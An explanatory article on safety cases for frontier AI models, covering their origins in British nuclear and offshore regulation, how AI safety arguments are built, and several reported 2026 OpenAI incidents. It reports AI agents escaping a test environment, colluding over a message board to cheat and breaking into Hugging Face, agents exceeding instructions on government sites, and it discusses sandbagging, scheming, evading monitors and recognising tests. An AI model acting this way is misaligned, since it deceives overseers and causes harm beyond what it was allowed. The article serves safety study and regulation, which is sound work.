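# Safety cases for frontier AI models and the conditions for independent review

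## What is a safety case, and why are AI developers expected to write one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or other reviewer decides whether to accept it. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since the 1960s and its offshore oil industry since the 1990s. The railways and the armed forces also use them. In 2024, several groups of researchers and a British government institute proposed that companies training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, should write them too.

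AI researchers usually take their definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe "for a given ...". The standard defines "safe" as free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safety case does not have to prove that harm is impossible.

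### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a primary school wants to take thirty children aged nine to a weekly swimming lesson in the town pool. The head teacher claims that the lesson is safe enough for these children in this pool. The evidence is each child's swimming test, the lifeguard's certificate, a pool plan showing a shallow end 90 centimetres deep, and a list of the children's heights.

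To be a safety case, the folder also needs an argument that explains why a child won't drown. Children drown when they get out of their depth, or tire, and nobody notices in time. Children who failed the test stay behind a rope in the shallow end, where even the shortest can stand with their head well above the water. The rest may go deeper, but a lifeguard with no other job watches that end. Each step rests on a particular paper, and a sceptical parent can challenge each one, for example by asking how old the test results are or who watches the deep end when the lifeguard has to help someone out of the water.

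Deep water is the hazard here, meaning a potential source of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The rope lowers the risk without removing the hazard.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. For a school taking children swimming, it might be that no child runs more risk than at an ordinary public session. The scope is this pool, these children and Tuesday mornings. If the school moves the lesson to a lake, the case no longer applies, even though all the certificates are still valid. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. That argument has to be about outcomes, so showing that the school followed the council's pool rules is not enough unless the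 school can also explain why following them keeps the children safe.

### Duty holders and two ways to write a rule

The duty holder is the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, such as the operator of an oil platform or the company that holds a reactor's site licence. (The Ministry of Defence uses the term for an individual, who is personally accountable for the people under their command.) British law rests on the principle that those who create risks must manage them, as *Ways of working*, government guidance for the nuclear industry, puts it. In a safety case regime, the duty holder therefore has to write the case.

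Prescriptive rules state the means of achieving safety. For example, a rule might require every pool to have one lifeguard per twenty swimmers, which an inspector can check by counting. Goal-setting regulation states the outcome and leaves the duty holder to show how it will get there. The usual British goal is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Barrell explained the phrase to engineers in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992), when he ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. A duty holder may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and may stop when these are so disproportionate to the risk that going further would be unreasonable. But the duty holder has to prove that it has reached that point.

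Safety cases go with goal-setting rules because, when the law doesn't state the means, somebody has to explain why the means a company chose are good enough. Such rules also create uncertainty, and firms in the nuclear industry have complained that it can be hard to work out what a goal requires and to produce evidence that they have met it. Not all British law is goal-setting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reminds its inspectors that only duties qualified by "reasonably practicable" work in this way.

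### Windscale and Piper Alpha

In 1957, a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The fire led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and, in 1959, to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The new law covered civilian power stations but exempted the UK Atomic Energy Authority's sites, including Windscale. Parliament consolidated the early statutes in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of the safety case to that year. According to guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), licences under that Act still require nuclear operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

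A company might want to make its safety argument early to avoid expensive changes later. In the early 1970s, the inspectorate halted construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because one of its inspectors was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity utility a great deal of money. The utility did not want to face such objections halfway through a build again, which led to the preliminary safety report that an operator submits before construction starts.

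Offshore oil adopted safety cases later. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 workers in 1974, and further accidents elsewhere in Europe, British regulators began in 1984 to require hazard reports from dangerous sites on land, but not from installations in the North Sea. Department of Energy inspectors there enforced what the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) calls a "set of rigid regulations applied to all installations equally".

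On the night of 6 July 1988, a pump tripped on Piper Alpha, a production platform that Occidental Petroleum operated. The pump moved condensate, a light liquid that separates out of natural gas. The night shift tried to start the second pump, which was down for maintenance, without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line and that the plate fitted in its place was not leak-tight. Condensate escaped and exploded. The blast cut the main power and disabled the control room, and larger explosions followed. The disaster killed 167 men, and only 61 of those on the platform survived. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, pieced together this sequence over 13 months. It is the most likely sequence but not a certain one, because key witnesses were dead and most of the equipment lay on the seabed.

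Occidental's permit-to-work system was meant to prevent this mistake by stopping anyone from starting a machine that somebody else had taken apart. Vielvoye (1990), who summarised Cullen's findings for the Oil & Gas Journal, reports that managers had heard of no problems with the system and assumed that all was well. Government inspectors visited the platform in June 1988, weeks before the fire, but Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". He partly blamed understaffing and poor guidance, but he also doubted whether that type of inspection could ever test how well a company managed safety, which would mean that sending more inspectors to do the same thing would not have helped much.

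In Cullen's view, the old rules had not made operators work out for themselves what could destroy an installation, or show that their own management would keep those dangers under control. The regulations imposed solutions rather than objectives, had fallen behind the technology, and risked putting compliance ahead of wider safety considerations. Occidental could satisfy itself that its procedures existed while taking what Cullen called a superficial attitude to the risk of a major accident. The state could not do this analysis for operators either. The energy secretary later told Parliament that Cullen held no regulator could be expected to take direct responsibility for safety offshore (Hansard, 1991).

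Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them on the day it published his report. The energy secretary said that day (Hansard, 1990) that the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety and would write a safety case covering its management system, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, evacuation and rescue. New regulations would mostly set goals, though ministers expected to keep some detailed requirements.

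The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in November 1992. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), they took effect in May 1993 and gave existing installations until 30 November 1995 to comply. After that date it was unlawful to operate on the UK continental shelf without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The requirement for acceptance was new. Reports from chemical sites on land only had to give the regulator certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then decline to judge it. Judging a safety case well is difficult, however. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts how a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod in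 2006 and killed all 14 people aboard, after the aircraft had been declared safe in a safety case.

### The stages of a model's life

A safety case for a platform can address each stage of its life, from design and construction to operation and dismantling. An AI model also goes through stages, and the danger differs between them.

The first is pretraining, in which the developer has a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. Buhl and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network with one trillion weights whose pretraining takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The pretrained network has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

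In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This is how developers turn a text predictor into something that answers questions or carries out long jobs by itself. However, a grader can reward only what it can detect, and a model may learn to score well in ways its developer never intended.

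The first people to use a model are often the developer's own staff, who use it for code and experiments before anyone outside has seen it. This is called internal deployment, and a model that can do damage can already do it at this stage. The developer may then release the model through an app or a programming interface, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. Or it may publish the weights, which it cannot get back once others have copied them.

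AI developers already publish system cards and safety frameworks. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a company-wide policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Buhl and colleagues reported in October 2024 that four companies had published a framework and sixteen had promised one.

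Neither a system card nor a framework is a safety case. A system card resembles the old reports from chemical sites, since a developer can fill one with accurate information without arguing that the information shows the model is safe. A framework has the same gap as the swimming example. A developer may show that its model stays below every danger threshold in its policy, but in a safety case the developer would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release.

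### How the idea reached AI

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues made an early and influential proposal for AI safety cases. They pointed to the six British industries that already used safety cases, and described the AI version as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if a developer deploys it in a particular setting. They focused on deployment decisions, but noted that the framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training.

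Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, added that safety cases suit AI regulation because AI was changing quickly and most of the expertise was inside the companies. A developer could choose whatever methods suited its system, and outsiders could look for weak steps in its explicit reasoning. They also sketched a simple example, without claiming that such a case would be sound, in which a developer argues that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because tests show that it lacks the necessary abilities.

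The third push came from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its 2024 plan, AISI said that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which could not yet cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Developers would need other arguments for much more capable models. AISI thought nobody yet knew how to write those arguments in full, so it set out to produce partial sketches. It could also cite two developers that had included safety cases in their own policies. Anthropic wrote of "affirmative cases" for a future class of models, and Google DeepMind wrote of a safety case that would be validated by a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguards.

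The parallel with the North Sea is useful but limited. Regulators in 2024 could hardly have written prescriptive rules for frontier models, because researchers did not agree on which features of a model or its training make it safe. That is a strong reason to make developers responsible for showing that their models are safe. But Cullen was asking operators to apply engineering that the industry largely had, whereas the arguments AISI described rested on open scientific questions. The 1992 regulations also prevented an operator from operating unless it could make its case, while a developer who failed to make its case under the 2024 proposals could still release the model.

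Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, object that the AI literature adopted the name but dropped much of the practice. Engineers in other industries develop the safety argument from the start of design until they retire the system. Most of the AI work, they find, justifies a finished model at the moment of deployment because tests turned up nothing bad. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. If none of the older methods carry over, they add, the example of older industries is no reason to write safety cases for AI. The criticism is a little unfair to AISI, whose 2024 definition already covered a "training or deployment context", but it fits most of what researchers wrote in those first two years. Developers now apply the idea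 to training as well as release, as OpenAI does in its September 2026 training guidelines.

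## How is a safety case for an AI model built, step by step?

A developer writing a safety case first has to define the system it covers. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, include everything that a model's safe operation depends on: all the copies of the model, the software that filters its answers, the contractors who read flagged conversations, and the procedures for restricting access. Suppose a company sells a coding model to businesses through an API, with a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. If the company defines the system as both the model and the filter, its argument can rely on the filter, but the company then has to show that the filter works and will stay switched on. If it publishes the weights instead, it can't rely on any filter, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one.

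The developer next states the top-level claim and the setting it applies to. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, 1,000 trial users have access through a chat window. They also set a deployment window, the period the case covers, which the developer can extend only after someone reassesses the case. The claim also needs a threshold, for which they use a probability of catastrophe, such as 0.1% over the window. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) instead use "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet measure such risks reliably enough to compare them with a number.

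A claim that a model won't cause a catastrophe is too vague to test, so the developer lists the ways it could be false. A customer might use the coding model to break into a hospital's network, a thief might copy the weights, or the model might plant flaws in the code it writes. Safety engineers keep such a list in a hazard log, often linked to a system that assigns someone to act on each entry. Feakins and colleagues say the usual order of work is to remove the hazard if possible, otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe, and then have the duty holder decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They doubt that AI researchers have settled what belongs on the list. They ask whether, if only catastrophes count, a model that pursues slightly the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do billions of dollars of damage.

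The developer then breaks the top-level claim into sub-claims that are small enough to check. Goemans and colleagues mainly do this in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no cyber risk" becomes a claim about each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about something hard to observe with one about something easier to observe, so that "the model is bad at finding security holes" becomes "the model fails this test of finding security holes". Decomposition depends on a side-claim that the list of parts is complete, and substitution depends on a side-claim that the test is a fair measure of the ability. A reviewer short of time should probably start with these side-claims, since a developer can report every test result accurately and still have chosen the wrong tests.

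At the lowest level of the argument, each claim should be specific enough for a piece of evidence to settle it, for example that the model scored no higher than a beginner in cybersecurity on a given set of tasks. The evidence might be test scores, experiments with human volunteers, expert opinion or an outside review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds data from models already in use to this list.

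Once the argument is laid out, the developer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence, and writes them into the case. Others should look for defeaters too. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that the writer send the case to a red team, which can return it with objections or pass it on to the decision-maker.

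Finally, the developer should state in the case what would reopen it. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a deployed model and regulators to revoke approval as soon as new evidence invalidates the case. For example, users may find a new way around the safeguards, the model may learn something dangerous while in use, or someone may invent better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Continued checks and revocation don't help much once the developer has published the weights.

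### Two ways to draw the argument

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Here is the same small argument in both, with indentation in place of boxes and arrows.

```
CAE
Claim: the model cannot help a beginner break into a hospital network
  Argument: use a test in place of the real attack
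    Claim: the model fails the test
      Evidence: test results
    Side-claim: the test is a fair stand-in for the attack
      Evidence: expert review

GSN
Goal: the model cannot help a beginner break into a hospital network
  Context: sold through a programming interface for six months
  Strategy: use a test in place of the real attack
    Assumption: the test is a fair stand-in for the attack
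    Goal: the model fails the test
      Solution: test results
```

A "goal" in GSN is a claim, and a "solution" is a reference to evidence. GSN has a sixth element, the justification, which explains why a strategy is sensible. CAE has fewer parts, and Goemans and colleagues chose it because newcomers find it easier to read. GSN is more established in Britain, where about three quarters of military aircraft had a GSN safety case by 2014, according to Feakins and colleagues. An author can leave an assumption unsupported in either notation, but the reader can at least see that the support is missing.

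### Four families of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for a model's safety into four families and explain them with the analogy of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby, in jail, or honest, or if the head of a reliable security firm vouches for it.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even with every restriction removed. A red team lists ways of causing the harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run but need similar skills. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on correct examples of those tasks. If the model still fails, and the tasks are fair proxies, it presumably can't cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues consider this argument practical and potentially strong, but they expect it to fail for more capable models. A model that could automate half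 of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

In a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards would stop the harm. It runs the same kind of test with the safeguards on while a red team tries to get past them. If the model might resist its developer, the developer has to show that it couldn't get around the restrictions even if it tried its best.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that it reliably won't. Testing alone can't establish this. The model may behave well only in the conditions under which it was tested, and a failure too rare to appear in tests will still occur once the model is used enough. Carmakers guard against rare brake failures by fitting separate brakes, and a developer could similarly have several models check one another. That works as long as the models don't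 all fail at once, which they might if they were trained on similar data or if the same trick works on all of them.

In the fourth family, deference, the developer relies on an AI adviser's judgement that another model is safe, and argues that this judgement is at least as good as that of the humans who would otherwise decide. The developer still needs to show that the adviser is trustworthy. This is hardest on questions people can't check themselves, which are also the ones on which they would most want to defer.

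Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the families in this order as models improved. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the first part of that order for misuse. It uses an inability case for models that lack dangerous capabilities and a case based on safeguards for models that have them.

### Arguing that a model cannot help hackers

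The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability case with blanks for a developer to fill in. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. Separate claims below it cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. A side-claim is that this list of risks is complete and that several acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one. The template develops only the claim about cyberattacks and leaves the rest for others to argue.

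That claim splits into separate claims about conventional and novel attacks. A developer can't test for an attack nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it offers evidence that it monitors for them, will revise the case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly. Feakins and colleagues criticize the template for attaching this evidence directly to the claim with no argument in between. A bigger problem is that the evidence shows only that the developer plans to react, which does not establish inability. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm could occur before the developer reacts, and that a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

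For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a person with no technical expertise who looks for and exploits security holes in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. A model's skills can be much more uneven than a person's, so this assumption, though fair for human hackers, may not hold for models.

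The developer next claims that the model scores below a set mark on two groups of proxy tasks, one for finding security holes and one for exploiting them. The tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can grade them. The developer then has to defend its choice of puzzles and mark. Ideally, it would measure how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. But volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals, and a developer that wants to release its model may be tempted to pick puzzles the model is bad at.

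The remaining claims are about how the developer runs the tests. The developer can let the model work alone, let a person give the model hints, or have volunteers use it as an assistant, and has to explain the choice. It reports the scores and has someone independent check the transcripts. It also claims that the tests drew out the model's full ability, which requires that the testers tried hard enough and that the model wasn't holding back. The template assumes, without evidence, that nothing else could make a test understate what a model can do.

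### A case for a model that could do harm

A developer cannot use an inability case if its model has the dangerous ability. Companies began to reach that point in 2025, when Anthropic, for example, switched on stricter safeguards for a new model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full case for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice in this case has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

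The top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
- With safeguards in place and the developer following its own policies, that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

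Most of the work goes into the middle claim. The developer has to show that its current estimate of the risk is below the threshold, that its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, and that it will correct the deployment within a month if the risk starts to rise.

To test the safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past them and records how long each request takes. Constant bans would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells the testers when they would have been banned and adds the time a real user would need to get another account. The results give a cautious estimate of the safeguards' strength only if the requests resemble those of real attackers, the safeguards are no stronger than those customers will face, and the red team is more skilled than an average novice and well paid for succeeding. The assistant also has to behave in the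 test as it would in ordinary use.

The developer puts these times into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds:

*Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are prepared to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer works out the risk without the assistant and the risk with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

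The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day with an unprotected assistant, finishing in 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. Many attackers will have given up by then. The calculation assumes that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that time is the only thing the assistant changes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors overstate the risk.

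They also simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time. A month would be far too long if an attacker could cause the harm in a few days, and they leave that problem open.

### A worked example with invented numbers

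A simpler version of the calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows which inputs matter. Suppose that 40 novices a year try to shut down a hospital's computers. Without the model, 0.5% of them succeed, or 0.2 successful attacks a year. With an unprotected model, 2.5% would succeed, or one attack a year, so the model adds 0.8. If safeguards remove 90% of that difference, 0.08 extra attacks a year remain, or one every twelve and a half years. This is below the developer's threshold of 0.1, so the model passes.

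The table makes each input 10% worse in turn.

| Input | Changed from | Changed to | Extra attacks a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.080 | |
| Attempts a year | 40 | 44 | 0.088 | 10% |
| Success rate without the model | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.082 | 2.5% |
| Success rate with the unprotected model | 2.5% | 2.75% | 0.090 | 12.5% |
| Share of the difference that safeguards remove | 90% | 81% | 0.152 | 90% |

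The conclusion depends most on the share of the added risk that gets past the safeguards, which nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. The model would reach the threshold if the safeguards removed 87.5% of the added risk instead of 90%, and few red teams could tell those two figures apart. The same error in measuring safeguards distorts the estimate of the remaining risk more when the safeguards are better. If a developer believes that its safeguards remove 99% of the added risk and they actually remove 98%, the remaining risk is twice its estimate.

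The number of attempts is more uncertain than the effect of the safeguards, because it comes from a survey of experts who may be badly wrong, while a red team can measure the safeguards. If there were 400 attempts a year instead of 40, the model would add 0.8 attacks, the same as with 40 attempts and no safeguards. But the number of attackers is unlikely to rise tenfold suddenly, whereas a universal jailbreak could make the safeguards useless within hours. This is a good reason to keep testing the safeguards after release, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

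### Tests that miss what a model can do

All these calculations start from tests of ability, and a model can often do more than a test shows. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes this elicitation gap, which Apollo Research, METR and AISI have all pointed out. Models that fail a task without tools often succeed with a better set-up. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when two teams test different models with different scaffolds, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores is due to the models.

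A model's test scores can also depend on how much computing it is allowed to use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models at AISI with ten to a thousand times the usual allowance of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, each attempt could use 5 million tokens, compared with a typical limit of 64,000 in published tests. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers. The larger allowance raised scores substantially in several fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, but much less on some tests.

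The newer models usually scored higher at the large allowances, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. If a developer keeps its testing budget fixed from one model to the next, the test may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than the last, and the evidence for an inability case would weaken as the models become more dangerous. The cybersecurity tests told the model when it had succeeded, which is a fairly realistic advantage because a real hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple on purpose, and a determined attacker could do better.

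They recommend that testers report how scores change with the allowance instead of giving a single score. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the developer hasn't found the limit of the model's ability. It can still make an inability case if it shows a wide margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of a dangerous task, since a model that fails even those is probably some way from managing the real one.

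### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated this as hypothetical in 2024 and thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it. They proposed fine-tuning as the main check, because training a model to succeed at a task should make it hard for the model to keep underperforming.

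Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the three honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The investigators then had 160 hours of working time to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

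Fine-tuning was much better at bringing out ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability case, because the developer only needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was sandbagging.

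The result may not carry over to the tests that matter most. Training worked only when the example came from the same kind of task. The tests had clear right answers, unlike a long hacking job with hundreds of steps. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider that harder situation. By scheming they mean that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They break the risk into three parts:

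*P(harm from scheming) = P(it can scheme) × P(it schemes, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)*

A developer can make its case by showing that any one of the three is very low. It can argue that the model isn't able to scheme, or that a scheming model couldn't do serious harm, either because it lacks the ability or because safeguards would stop it. It can also argue that a capable model wouldn't want to scheme, but Balesni and colleagues use this claim only as support because they think the science behind such claims is too young.

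The simplest argument would be that the model is unable to scheme, but a model that can scheme can also sandbag, so it might deliberately fail the test of that ability. Developers can get around this problem as long as the model has to reason in plain text that someone monitors. Monitoring would be much less reliable if the model could disguise that reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that it would be impossible if the model could scheme without writing anything down. Fine-tuning also has limits here, because each step in a long task depends on what the model did before, and the model may soon be in a situation that none of its training examples covered.

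In 2025, Google DeepMind published tests for an inability argument. Five measured stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get round it. Eleven measured situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and to use what it works out. None of the frontier models it tested showed worrying levels of either, which supported an inability argument for the models of early 2025. The results don't support the same argument for later models, and models have since become better at telling a test from real use, which is part of situational awareness.

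### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Asking a model directly may overstate how often it would notice a test unprompted, and the method assumes that the model answers honestly. But the ability doesn't depend on being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test prompts and real ones.

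It is less clear whether models act on this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally in it, but a developer can't assume that it will.

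The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues includes the claim that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. They gave two reasons for this. First, a model with bad goals would be unlikely to want to help novices with this particular harm, and better test recognition doesn't affect that. Second, models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The second reason rested on research from 2024 and is harder to defend now. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

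## What have developers written about their own models so far?

Most of what AI developers have published about the dangers of their models is either a policy for future models or a set of test results. The most explicit attempt to go further is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from 28 September 2026. OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

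The company published the guidelines during its second training pause in three months. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models took actions on other people's computers that nobody had requested.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when some of them left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working through a task with tools) were each supposed to be in their own sealed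 environment, but they used a message board to help one another cheat on the test. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which held the answers.

OpenAI had missed several chances to spot this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. If the company had kept a safety case for its test environments, that observation would have been a defeater for any claim that the environments kept agents apart, and someone would have had to address it.

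OpenAI's technical report on the incident concluded that the guardrails on its customer-facing models would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But those guardrails were not in place during the test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

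A safety case written only for release could therefore have been sound and still have failed to cover the danger. Suppose OpenAI had argued that customers could safely use this model because the production guardrails would catch an attempted break-in. OpenAI says the guardrails would have caught this one, but it happened before the model was released, so the safety case would not have applied.

OpenAI's policies had a similar gap. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* committed the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would also require safeguards during development. This second rule works only if the company knows how capable a model is during training, when it has had the least time to find out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers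 externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July incident showed the harm that can result from the narrow focus on deployment that Feakins and colleagues had criticised four months earlier.

### Two pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let the work restart one job at a time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they behaved as intended. Part of the reason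 was a forthcoming model, Astra, which OpenAI had decided on 7 August might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

According to the same post, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company in a race has a reason to cut back on monitoring that uses this much computing power, so a reviewer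 should want evidence that it is still running as well as evidence that it works.

The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

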